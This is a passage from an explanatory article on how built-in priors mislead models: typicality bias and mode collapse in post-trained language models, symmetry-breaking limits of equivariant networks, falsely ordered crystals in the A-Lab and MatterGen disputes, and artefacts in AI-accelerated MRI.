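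Zhang and colleagues model the reward that post-training tries to increase as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer. The first term is the answer's real usefulness. In the second term, α is the strength of the bias and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives the answer, used as a proxy for typicality. The last term is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

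Post-training usually balances this reward against a penalty for moving too far from the base model. It looks for the probabilities π that maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. The known solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Putting the biased reward into this formula turns the typicality term into exp(α log π_ref / β), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term cancels because it is the same for every answer. The result is

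π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, then γ is greater than 1, and the distribution becomes *sharper*, with more of the probability on answers that were already common. Suppose a base model gives two equally good answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that α equals β, so γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.84 and 0.16. With γ at 5, the more common answer would appear about 99% of the time, even though it is no better than the other.

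Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, each with a standard error of about 0.07. In a second test, on four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

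The first test is stronger because it controls for correctness. But a fluent, well-organised answer may be more probable and also more helpful, so some of the measured effect could reflect a justified preference. The second test doesn't control for correctness, and one of its datasets contains judgements by GPT-4 instead of people.

These estimates of α support the existence of a bias, but they do not give a value for γ, so they leave open how much sharpening the bias causes. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the researchers measured the average per *token*, the word or part of a word that a model handles at one time. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is the same as 0.0057 on the total. If β were 0.1, γ would be about 1.06, which would change the 0.7 in the example to only 0.71. Using 0.57 directly would give a γ of 6.7 and change the 0.7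 to 0.997.

### When sharpening produces errors

Suppose only one of the two answers is right. If the right answer has probability 0.7, squaring raises the model's accuracy from 70% to 84%. If it has probability 0.3, accuracy falls from 30% to 16%. Sharpening causes errors only when the right answer is less typical than a wrong one.

Post-training also rewards correctness, and this reward can outweigh the bias. In the second case, the right answer becomes more common than it was in the base model only if the extra reward for being right exceeds α × log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85α. The more unusual the right answer, the larger this reward must be.

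Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, prove a general rule. If A is the probability that a sampled answer is correct, then

dA/dγ = A(1 − A)δ

where δ is the average log-probability of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones. A little more sharpening helps if δ is positive and hurts if it is negative. Since δ itself changes as γ rises, sharpening can help at first and then do harm. The researchers tried five exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 mathematics problems. One problem needed an exponent of 16 for its best accuracy, while another reached 100% at 2.

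Sharpening often helps. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du sampled answers from a sharpened base model without further training. On reasoning tasks, this method matched and sometimes beat a leading form of reinforcement learning, which suggests that the base model's more probable answers were often correct. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that following the sharpened distribution closely helps only if the base model is already reasonably well suited to the task.

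A right answer can also lose when it is the most common one overall. Suppose a model can reach the right answer by three lines of reasoning, each with a probability of 12%, and one wrong answer by a single line with a probability of 24%. The other 40% is spread over 40 other wrong answers at 1% each. The right answer has a total probability of 36%, so it would usually win a vote among many samples. Squaring the probability of each line and rescaling the results to sum to 100% raises the right answer to 41% and the main wrong answer to 55%. The model now gives the right answer more often, but the wrong one would usually win the vote, because each line of reasoning to the right answer was less probable than the line to the wrong one.

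Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this effect in real models. They sharpened the probabilities of complete answers by raising them to the fourth power, then took the most common final result. This was less accurate than taking the most common result without sharpening in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

### Mode collapse

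When several answers are equally good, sharpening reduces variety without making any answer false. In severe cases, called *mode collapse*, a model keeps returning a few of the many acceptable outputs. Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars and got the same joke about a fork in the road each time. A user who asked only once would not notice a problem.

Some loss of variety is desirable, because a base model's varied outputs include many bad ones. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), a base model's outputs were about three times as diverse as those of its post-trained version, but another language model scored the post-trained outputs almost six times higher for quality. Measured variety also depends on how answers are grouped. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that the share of questions on which all ten sampled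 answers fell into one group rose from 1% in a base model to 28.5% in its post-trained version. The answers were grouped by shared pairs of words, so two differently worded answers with the same meaning could count as different.

Loss of variety becomes an error when a task calls for answers in particular proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose between A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose A in all 200 attempts, though it gave the correct probabilities when asked to describe the distribution. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts.

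This matters for researchers who use language models to imitate survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave the model descriptions of people and asked it opinion questions, repeating each pairing of description and question 50 times. The answer never changed in 57% of pairings. Each answer might be reasonable for the person described, but the overall results were far from those of a real survey, with an average total variation distance of 0.46 (0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap). Asking the model to estimate the distribution of answers in a single request reduced the distance to 0.22.

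Zhang and colleagues use the same ability to restore variety by prompting a model for several answers with a probability for each. Creative writing produced this way was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as writing requested one answer at a time. Post-training therefore preserves some of a model's ability to give less typical answers, even when the model seldom gives them.

### Other causes of lost variety

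Typicality bias is unlikely to be the only cause. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on five simple sampling tasks. The average distance from the requested distribution was about 0.2 for each base model and between 0.34 and 0.54 after post-training. One of the three, Mistral-7B, was post-trained on example answers without reinforcement learning from human preferences, yet its distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45. In another model family, OLMo-2, the distance grew at every stage of post-training, starting with the stage that uses only example answers.

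Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found a similar pattern in short stories. They followed two families of models through post-training and measured how predictable each family's stories were with a model from the other. Post-training made each token 7% to 9% less surprising in one family and 24% to 25% less surprising in the other, and nearly all of the change came before preference training. When the same models judged pairs of stories, training barely increased their preference for the more predictable story. The researchers estimated an increase of less than one percentage point, but could not rule out an increase of about five.

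Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety by itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that a model trained only to maximise reward does best by putting all its probability on the single best output, even if the reward is perfect. The penalty for moving away from the base model counteracts this, but a weak penalty may not be enough. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small penalty weight, β, can lead to mode collapse when the model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 models from one family and found that the same method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the training data.

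Training can also produce plausible errors without favouring typical text, for example by making wrong answers more convincing to people or by rewarding a guess more than "I don't know".

### Outputs that vary too much

Post-trained models do not always have too little variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divide the model's match probability by the match probability for the people it is supposed to imitate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too diverse. Computer programs almost never match exactly, so for these they score structural similarity instead.

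Of four post-trained models tested, three had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large opinion surveys, so their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, two of the four models wrote programs that were too similar to one another, while the other two wrote more varied programs than human programmers did. The lowest typical ratio was 0.74.

The researchers then trained the models further on human answers (*fine-tuning*). They prove that fine-tuning on a limited number of examples can leave a model either too uniform or too diverse, depending on where it starts and what it is learning. One model that began close to the human level on a survey became much too uniform, with a ratio of 2.22, before it recovered. Small models trained from scratch on an artificial language were too diverse when they had the fewest examples. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four models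 came within 10% of the human level on every survey. The programs also moved towards the human level, both from too uniform and from too diverse.

These results show that training on enough examples from the right population can correct the amount of variety. But a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the answers are right. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a model that chooses A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time also has a ratio of 1.

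## When symmetry and order are assumed and the object lacks them

When designers build a regularity prior into the network itself, more training data won't remove it. In physics and chemistry, they often build in symmetry. Programs that search for new crystals have made the related assumption of order, and have predicted neatly arranged atoms where the real material contains a random mixture.

### Why an equivariant network cannot break a symmetry

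An *equivariant network* is a network whose output rotates, reflects or permutes in step with its input. If someone turns a molecule by 30 degrees, the forces that the network predicts on its atoms turn by 30 degrees too. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples in many orientations. In symbols, a network f is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every operation g in a chosen group, such as all rotations.

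This property has a cost. Suppose that g leaves the input unchanged, so g·x = x. Then

g·f(x) = f(g·x) = f(x)

and g leaves the output unchanged as well. The first equality is the definition of equivariance, and the second holds because g·x is x. A deterministic equivariant network therefore passes every symmetry of its input on to its output. The output can have extra symmetries, but it can't have fewer.

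Curie's principle states that an effect is at least as symmetric as its cause. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, proved this for equivariant networks and tested it on simple shapes. One network quickly learned to deform a rectangle into a square accurately, but a second could not learn to deform the square into a rectangle, however long it was trained.

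Suppose the square has corners at (±1, ±1) and the rectangle has corners at (±2, ±1). A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged, so it must also leave the network's output unchanged, which rules out the rectangle. The network in the experiment gave each corner two equally strong destinations, one for each orientation of the rectangle. If it had to output a single position for each corner, the squared error would be smallest at (±1.5, ±1.5), which is a larger square with the right centre but the wrong shape.

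An ordinary network trained on both tall and wide rectangles would also compromise between them, but the equivariant network does so even if every rectangle in its training data is wide.

*Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* (Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chemistry. Benzene is a flat ring of six carbon atoms, each carrying one hydrogen, and it looks the same after a sixth of a turn. Replacing two of the hydrogens with chlorine gives dichlorobenzene, which lacks this symmetry. A deterministic rotation-equivariant network can't produce dichlorobenzene from benzene, because it has to treat all six positions alike. The same problem affects generative models that compress an object into a short internal code and then rebuild it. The code is often more symmetric than the object, and an equivariant decoder can't remove the extra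 symmetry.

When there are two correct answers, a network that assumes symmetry can be forced to return the worst point between them. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) gives the example of a particle whose energy at position x is (x² − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1 and x = −1. Reflecting the energy curve about zero leaves it unchanged, so a reflection-equivariant network must return a position that equals its own negative. The only such position is 0, where the energy is higher than anywhere else between the two stable positions.

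### Ways to break the symmetry

The right remedy depends on why the output is less symmetric than the input. Xie and Smidt illustrate the two possible reasons with a magnet. If a piece of iron sits in a strong magnetic field, its regions line up with the field. This is *explicit* symmetry breaking, and a network that fails to predict the direction is missing an input. If the iron cools with no field around it, each region settles in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. This is *spontaneous* symmetry breaking, and the network isn't missing an input.

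For the explicit case, Smidt and colleagues let the network learn the missing input. They gave it extra input numbers, all starting at zero, and trained it normally until its error stopped falling. They then alternated between adjusting the network and adjusting the extra numbers. This works because the error depends on the target as well as the input, so the adjustments can be less symmetric than the original input. In the square-to-rectangle task, the learned numbers distinguished one axis from the other and kept all the symmetries of the rectangle. For perovskites, crystals built from linked octahedra that can tilt, the method recovered a separate rotation axis for each octahedron, in agreement with conventional symmetry analysis.

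The method uses the network's failure to reveal an asymmetry in the data that the inputs don't explain. A scientist can then look for the cause, such as an uneven magnetic field in the apparatus.

In the spontaneous case, the network must pick one of several equally good answers. Xie and Smidt supply a *symmetry-breaking set* of extra inputs, such as arrows pointing in different directions. The network receives one at random, and each leads to a different answer. The set as a whole must respect the symmetry, which is hard to arrange. For example, suppose the arrows point at the corners of a triangular prism. If the prism turns by 180 degrees, its symmetry operations stay the same, but the same arrows now point at its edges. A set chosen only from the symmetry operations must therefore include both kinds of arrow. The user must also detect the symmetries of the inputs and outputs.

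Lawrence and colleagues describe the general principle that a probability distribution can be equivariant even if its individual samples are not. Starting from benzene, a model could assign equal probability to each rotated copy of a dichlorobenzene molecule. The distribution would keep benzene's sixfold symmetry, and every sample would be a proper dichlorobenzene.

Hendriks, Rokoš and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems*, built such a model with flow matching, a relative of diffusion that also starts from random noise. They tested it on several problems, including a straight beam under increasing pressure from above, which eventually buckles to the left or the right with equal probability. A deterministic model can only average the two outcomes, which gives a beam that never buckles. In an example with 50 predictions, the flow-matching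 model reproduced both outcomes. During training, they compared each noisy starting point with the closest of the equivalent answers, so the model did not have to push samples across the gap between them.

Sampling solves the problem if any of the equivalent answers will do, for example when a chemist doesn't mind how a dichlorobenzene molecule is oriented. But a sample can't supply information that the input lacks, as with the pairs of numbers that share a total. An engineer who wants to know which way a particular beam has already buckled will therefore get a realistic picture of it buckled the wrong way half the time.

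### Order and disorder in crystals

A crystal is a small arrangement of atoms, the *unit cell*, that repeats in all directions. In an *ordered* crystal, each site in the cell always holds the same element. In a *disordered* one, two or more elements share a site at random. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a mixed crystal in which chlorine keeps its own sites while sodium and potassium share the others. Crystallographers describe a shared site by its average contents, such as 70% sodium and 30% potassium. (Atoms can also be disordered in their positions, but that is a separate matter.)

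The disordered version usually has more symmetry. Suppose a row of sites holds equal numbers of atoms A and B. If they alternate, as in ABABAB, the row looks the same only after a shift of two sites. If they are mixed at random, every site is half A and half B on average, so a shift of one site is enough. Ordering the atoms makes neighbouring sites different, which removes the one-site symmetry.

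Whether a real material is ordered depends on a balance between energy and entropy. In *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, a 2026 review by Peng and Zhong, the free energy of mixing is

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

where ΔH is the energy cost or benefit of mixing, T is the temperature and ΔS is the entropy of mixing. For a completely random mixture,

ΔS = −N k Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

where N is the number of shared sites, k is Boltzmann's constant and xᵢ is the fraction of those sites that element i occupies. With two elements in equal amounts, the entropy term is worth about 0.06 electronvolts per site at 1,000 kelvin. An ordered arrangement with a smaller energy advantage than this would lose to the random mixture at that temperature. It could still be the most stable arrangement at absolute zero.

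Most large-scale predictions leave this competition out. The standard way to calculate a material's energy, density functional theory, needs a definite atom on every site and normally describes materials at absolute zero. Databases of such calculations therefore contain ordered crystals. A generative model trained on them also returns a list of definite atoms, so it cannot represent a site that is half magnesium and half nickel. If the real material is disordered, the model cannot output the correct structure. At best, it can return one particular ordering of the right elements on roughly the right sites. Peng and Zhong warn that this approach may predict too many highly ordered structures.

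### The A-Lab dispute

In 2023 Google DeepMind released GNoME, a set of up to 2.2 million predicted stable crystals. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, then tried to make some predicted materials. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and its software used X-ray measurements to check whether each synthesis had worked. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

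Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluding that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They reviewed 36 syntheses that the laboratory had classed as full successes and found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of them. Eighteen had very poor fits to the X-ray data. In eight, the structure that the A-Lab fitted to the data was not the one it had predicted. Three compounds already appeared in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main database of experimental crystals. The most common error, in 24 of the 36, was to predict an ordered version of a known disordered compound without evidence that the product was ordered.

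The X-ray evidence consists of peaks at angles that depend on how the atoms repeat. Order often adds peaks or changes their heights, so chemists can check for it. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ would have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The spacing between its atoms was also exactly what chemists would expect from a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a long-studied material. For Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, order would have raised one peak from 33% to 59% of the strongest peak's height, and the A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimated that peak.

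In other cases, the X-ray data could not show whether the compound was ordered. Five of the targets were lead-antimony oxides, and other chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. For the one containing tin, the calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered forms are almost identical, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays very similarly. A good fit to the ordered structure is therefore almost no evidence that the compound is ordered. Leeman and colleagues preferred the known, disordered compound because they saw no need to assume a new one. They did not claim that their own fits were definitive, since they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs.

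Even when the elements and the overall framework are right, the difference between an ordered and a disordered structure matters because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. Someone who wanted the predicted compound for its properties could get a material with different ones.

Gerbrand Ceder, who co-wrote the A-Lab paper, replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he argued that further data confirmed the syntheses, but accepted that a human could do a better analysis and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

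In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes; the other four were inconclusive. These are not the same 36 samples that Leeman and colleagues reviewed. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

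The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* counts a synthesis as successful if it produces "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target. This reasonably tests whether a robot can make a compound with roughly the intended structure. But a sample can pass without having the arrangement of atoms that made the prediction look new, so the objection about order still stands.

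### Family trees of crystals

Leeman and colleagues searched for disordered relatives by hand. Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*. They call the disordered crystal a *parent* and each ordered arrangement of its atoms a *child*. Starting from an ordered crystal, their program treats two or more of its elements as the same element and recalculates the symmetry. It tries every such combination, of which a four-element crystal has 11. If a result matches a disordered crystal in the ICSD, the program has found a parent. For example, treating magnesium and nickel as one element in the A-Lab target MgTi₂NiO₆ gives a known mineral-like structure in which the two metals share a site.

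The researchers applied this to 35 of the A-Lab's reported successes and found that 22 had known disordered parents. The program found 21 of these, and Leeman and colleagues had identified the other by hand. In three cases the program found a parent where the earlier review had only suspected one.

A known parent compound shows that the prediction was less new than it seemed, and it gives chemists a specific alternative to test. Proving that the A-Lab's sample was disordered still requires evidence from the sample itself.

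The program can also miss parents, because it can find only those already reported. In a sample of 50,000 GNoME structures, only 0.73% had a known disordered parent. Yamazaki and colleagues do not conclude that GNoME is largely free of the problem, because many of its predictions lie in little-explored regions of chemistry and their parents may not be in any database. They also point to manual checks by Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), which linked many GNoME candidates to plausible disordered parents.

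### MatterGen and the benchmark of generative models

Unlike GNoME, whose predictions came from large-scale screening, Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures from noise. To demonstrate the model, its developers had a laboratory make one of the predicted materials, TaCr₂O₆. The product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing sites, and the developers presented it as a disordered version of a new compound.

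Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified the compound as a known material. Chemists first reported a tantalum-chromium oxide with this structure in 1971 and worked out the positions of its atoms the following year. It was in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check whether predictions were new, and the training data contained at least three ordered versions of it, each with an artificial arrangement of the two metals.

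There is some room for argument, because the known material has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, and nobody had reported the exact ratio of one to two. Juelsholt replies that the two metals were already known to mix over a wide range, so a new ratio is just another point in that range. The sample also seems to have missed the intended ratio. Juelsholt reanalysed the same X-ray data and found about 43% tantalum and 57% chromium. This analysis fitted the data better than the original, which had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate. Juelsholt acknowledges that the new figure could also be wrong, because details of the instrument are missing.

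This is only one compound, and Juelsholt could not match any of MatterGen's other public predictions to known materials, except for some iron-based oxides. Yamazaki and colleagues provide broader evidence. They took 10,000 crystals from each of ten generative models, all trained on the MP-20 dataset, and measured how many had a known disordered parent. Seven of the models place atoms freely in the unit cell. The other three follow crystal symmetry rules, so choosing a position for one atom also fixes the positions of its symmetric copies.

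| Model | Constrained by crystal symmetry | Crystals with a known disordered parent |
|---|---|---|
| MiAD | No | 14.24% |
| ADiT | No | 12.61% |
| MatterGen | No | 6.88% |
| Chemeleon2-RL | No | 6.65% |
| CrystalDiT | No | 5.05% |
| DiffCSP | No | 4.88% |
| DiffCSP++ | Yes | 4.48% |
| FlowMM | No | 4.23% |
| SymmCD | Yes | 3.83% |
| WyFormer | Yes | 3.40% |

Yamazaki and colleagues conclude that the symmetry-constrained models are 2 to 4 times less prone to this error. The factor of 2 matches the average rates, 7.8% for the unconstrained models and 3.9% for the constrained ones, and the factor of 4 matches the gap between MiAD and WyFormer. On a larger training set, the gap between MatterGen (3.67%) and WyFormer (0.96%) was also nearly fourfold.

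The difference is less clear for individual models. FlowMM has no symmetry constraint, yet it did slightly better than DiffCSP++. DiffCSP and its symmetry-constrained successor, DiffCSP++, offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance. The models also differ in which elements they combine. A model that tends to generate unexplored combinations would score well simply because nobody has reported the parents.

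Some of these errors come from the training data. In MP-20, 23% of the crystals have a known disordered parent, so these examples may show an order that the real material lacks. A model can learn them perfectly and still be wrong about the structure of the material a chemist would synthesize.

### The false regularity was order, not symmetry

These errors arise because the models assumed that each site in a crystal always holds the same element. Imposing that regularity on a random mixture breaks the mixture's symmetry, so the predicted crystals are less symmetric than their real parents.

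The benchmark shows this most clearly in P1 crystals, which have no symmetry except that their unit cell repeats. They make up fewer than 1% of the crystals in the ICSD but nearly half of the output of some unconstrained models. For each of the seven unconstrained models, P1 structures made up between nearly half and almost all of the crystals with known disordered parents.

A stability calculation doesn't reliably catch crystals wrongly generated as ordered. Yamazaki and colleagues checked such P1 crystals from MiAD and MatterGen with density functional theory and found 80% to 90% of them close to stable. The calculation compares definite arrangements of atoms, so a good result for one ordering of a mixture doesn't show that the atoms would ever settle into it.

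A prior for symmetry can therefore reduce errors that a prior for order causes. A model constrained to the symmetries of real crystals has less freedom to assign elements to sites in an arbitrary low-symmetry pattern. But the constraint does not remove the assumption of order. The three constrained models still fill every site with one element, and they produced hundreds of crystals with known disordered parents.

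Models that generate 3D shapes also produce too little symmetry. Caytuiro and Sipiran (2025), in *Symmetry Matters*, tested models that generate objects such as aeroplanes, cars and chairs as point clouds. They reflected each object in its central plane and measured the distance between the original and its mirror image, adjusted for the object's size. The generated objects were less symmetric than the real ones in the training data, although the models scored competitively on standard tests.

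The researchers then trained the models on objects they had made perfectly symmetric, and the outputs still fell well short of perfect symmetry. Even with symmetric starting noise, the models could produce lopsided objects. A model may not learn a regularity even when every training example has it, so a reviewer can't assume that every generative model errs towards symmetry. Caytuiro and Sipiran solved the problem by training the models on half-objects and mirroring the results, which makes every output symmetric.

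### When to assume symmetry

An equivariant network assumes that the rule connecting inputs to outputs is the same in every orientation. Unlike mirroring, it does not assume that each object is symmetric. Most molecules have little or no symmetry, and for an input with none, the proof above places no restriction on the output. Equivariance can also help when the input is symmetric and only noise makes the measured output slightly lopsided. Xie and Smidt point out that the network removes this noise because it can't reproduce it.

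Equivariance causes errors when the input is symmetric but the true output is not. Developers can check for this before training by comparing each input's symmetries with its target's. If the target has fewer, and noise doesn't explain the difference, they need to add the missing cause of the asymmetry to the input or let the model sample from several answers.

Mirroring relies on the strong assumption that every object is symmetric. This is mostly harmless for a designer who wants new chairs. But if someone is reconstructing a particular car with a dent in its left door, the mirrored model can show a dent in both doors or in neither, and either result would look plausible.

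A claim that a crystal is new because its atoms are ordered needs evidence of that order. Leeman and colleagues recommend that anyone predicting a new inorganic material explicitly consider disorder, and that anyone who makes one check whether a known material explains the measurements equally well.

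## Errors in reconstructed medical images and protein structures

Researchers can often test medical images and protein structures more strongly than chemists could test crystals, where the measurements sometimes fitted both an ordered and a disordered arrangement of atoms. They may be able to compare the output with a slower scan of the same patient or an X-ray structure of the same protein. They can also edit the anatomy or the protein on a computer and check whether the output changes as it should.

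### What fast MRI scans leave out

In 2020 Vegard Antun, Anders Hansen and colleagues tested six neural networks that reconstruct images from incomplete scans, four for MRI and two for CT, which builds images from X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *Diagnostic errors may stem from AI-based reconstructions* describes their three tests:

- The researchers made tiny changes to the input, choosing the ones that did the most damage. Some of these changes filled the images with artefacts.
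- They made small changes to the anatomy, such as adding a tumour. Five of the six networks blurred or removed details.
- They changed how much data the scanner supplied. Three of the networks produced worse images from a larger share of the data.

Haller et al. (2025) reply in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that such precisely tailored noise is extremely unlikely in a real scan, and that other studies found these networks fairly robust to it. This reply applies to the first test but not the second, because real patients have tumours.

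Iagaru and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the second test. They took real brain scans, simulated an eightfold faster scan, and copied anatomical details from one image into another. From each detail they first removed the part that the fast scan would have recorded, so that the edited image and the original gave almost the same measurements. (In the terms used earlier, what remained of the detail lay almost entirely in the null space.)

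A U-Net then produced almost the same picture from both sets of measurements, and that picture resembled the unedited scan. It left out blood vessels that the researchers had added and kept ones that they had erased. It also left out a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the middle of the brain, that was in the edited image.

A mass from another patient's scan gave a different result. The fast scan recorded so much of the mass that removing the recorded part considerably changed how the mass looked. A network whose output matched the measurements therefore could not have added the unaltered mass to a scan of someone without one.

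These edited images are artificial, and commercial products usually speed up a scan by a factor of two to four, not eight. Iagaru and colleagues also searched more than 16,500 real brain images for two whose fast scans differed by no more than noise, and found no such pair. Such pairs may still exist among patients, so a hospital can't rely on a search of this dataset to identify ambiguous scans.

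### The Deep Resolve Boost study

Many hospitals already use neural networks to speed up MRI. One product, Deep Resolve Boost, turns a scanner's raw data into an image and removes noise at one of three strengths. Its manufacturer, Siemens Healthineers, promises a complete knee examination in two minutes "without compromising image resolution" (*Deep Resolve Boost*, product page). In a more ordinary example, from *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* (2025), a scan of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, took 2 minutes 37 seconds with the product and 3 minutes 51 seconds without it.

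Hakim, Rohner and colleagues (2026) assessed the product in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for neuroradiology*. They compared accelerated scans that used it with standard scans. An MRI examination usually contains several *sequences*, each a set of images made with particular scanner settings, and most of the results that Iagaru and colleagues quote from the study are percentages of sequences:

| Finding for accelerated scans | Share |
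|---|---|
| Good or fair image quality | 94.5% of cases |
| Quality as good as the standard scan or better | 95.7% of sequences |
| Artefacts more pronounced than in the standard scan | 27.3% of sequences |
| New artefacts | 84.8% of sequences |

If the percentages all refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80% of the accelerated sequences had a new artefact and were still rated at least as good as the standard scan. The new artefacts were common in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. The accelerated images also showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly.

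FLAIR images of two patients showed new artefacts in the temporal lobes that looked like possible signs of disease. FLAIR suppresses the signal from fluid so that many brain lesions stand out as bright spots. Overall, the accelerated images looked slightly better than the standard ones because they had less noise. Hakim and colleagues checked the suspicious areas against other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, and found no lesions there. Like the second instrument in the two-number example, the other sequences supplied information that the fast scan lacked.

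The 84.8% figure includes artefacts that a radiologist would recognise or ignore, so it does not measure how often the product shows disease that isn't there. The accelerated scans collected less data and also used different reconstruction software. Either change could have caused an artefact, so the comparison does not show how many artefacts came from the network's prior.

*Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* (2026) compared two reconstructions of the same raw breast MRI data, one conventional and one made with Deep Resolve Boost and a companion product, Deep Resolve Sharp, so any difference between the images came from the software. The measured contrast barely rose with the software, but readers saw substantially more contrast because the images had sharper boundaries and less noise. This can help a radiologist notice a real lesion,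 but it also means that an image can look more informative when the scanner has recorded nothing extra.

### Lesions that vanish or appear

Haller et al. are less concerned about commercial products, judging that invented or vanishing lesions are probably rare at the usual two- to fourfold acceleration. They also state that nobody had reported such lesions with commercial tools under recommended protocols. The Deep Resolve Boost results seem to contradict the latter claim, unless those scans were faster than recommended.

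Haller et al. acknowledge that the question is poorly studied. They asked manufacturers for peer-reviewed studies of their products and compiled 93. Of these, 94% assessed how good the images looked, and 90% measured noise or contrast over large regions. Only 29% clearly included a separate analysis of small lesions, where errors are most likely to go unnoticed. The low rate of reported hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that hallucinations are rare.

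The review also describes a patient whose very small probable brain metastases were visible on a standard scan, seemed to disappear on a follow-up with a commercial AI method, and were visible again on the next standard scan. The reviewers checked that small differences in the position of the image slices did not explain the change. In another patient, an accelerated scan of the lower spine showed what could have been a tumour, but a standard scan several days later was normal. The AI may not have caused this error, because shortening a scan can also change how bright the spinal fluid appears.

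An experimental, non-commercial super-resolution program added a false lesion to an image of one brain. It also erased a small fluid-filled space around a blood vessel and enlarged a neighbouring space. Haller et al. point out that a standard measurement of noise or contrast over a large region could still have improved despite these errors.

Some errors are too small to see in any one image but bias later measurements. In one study of people with multiple sclerosis, average brain volume measured 0.9% lower on AI-accelerated scans than on standard scans, while the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, measured 4% larger. A healthy brain shrinks by about 1% a year, and the brain of someone with Alzheimer's disease by about 3%. If a patient switched to accelerated scans between two visits, the drop in measured volume could therefore be mistaken for most of a year's normal shrinkage.

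Radiologists can look for signs of a false lesion, such as an unnatural shape or a structure that appears on only one slice or one type of image. But an accelerated sequence usually replaces the standard one, so they can't make the most direct check, which is to compare the two images.

### Studies with radiologists

Several recent studies found that learned reconstruction helps people who read medical scans. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) had three readers assess scans from 47 patients. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2∗-Weighted Images*, the same group (2025) reported better detection of microbleeds, tiny deposits left by past bleeding, in 69 patients. They checked the three readers' findings against a separate 3D scan used as the reference.

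Both studies compared super-resolution with an ordinary deep-learning reconstruction. They support using super-resolution over the older method, but they do not show how either method's images compare with conventional ones. They also show that sharper detail from a network can be real and useful.

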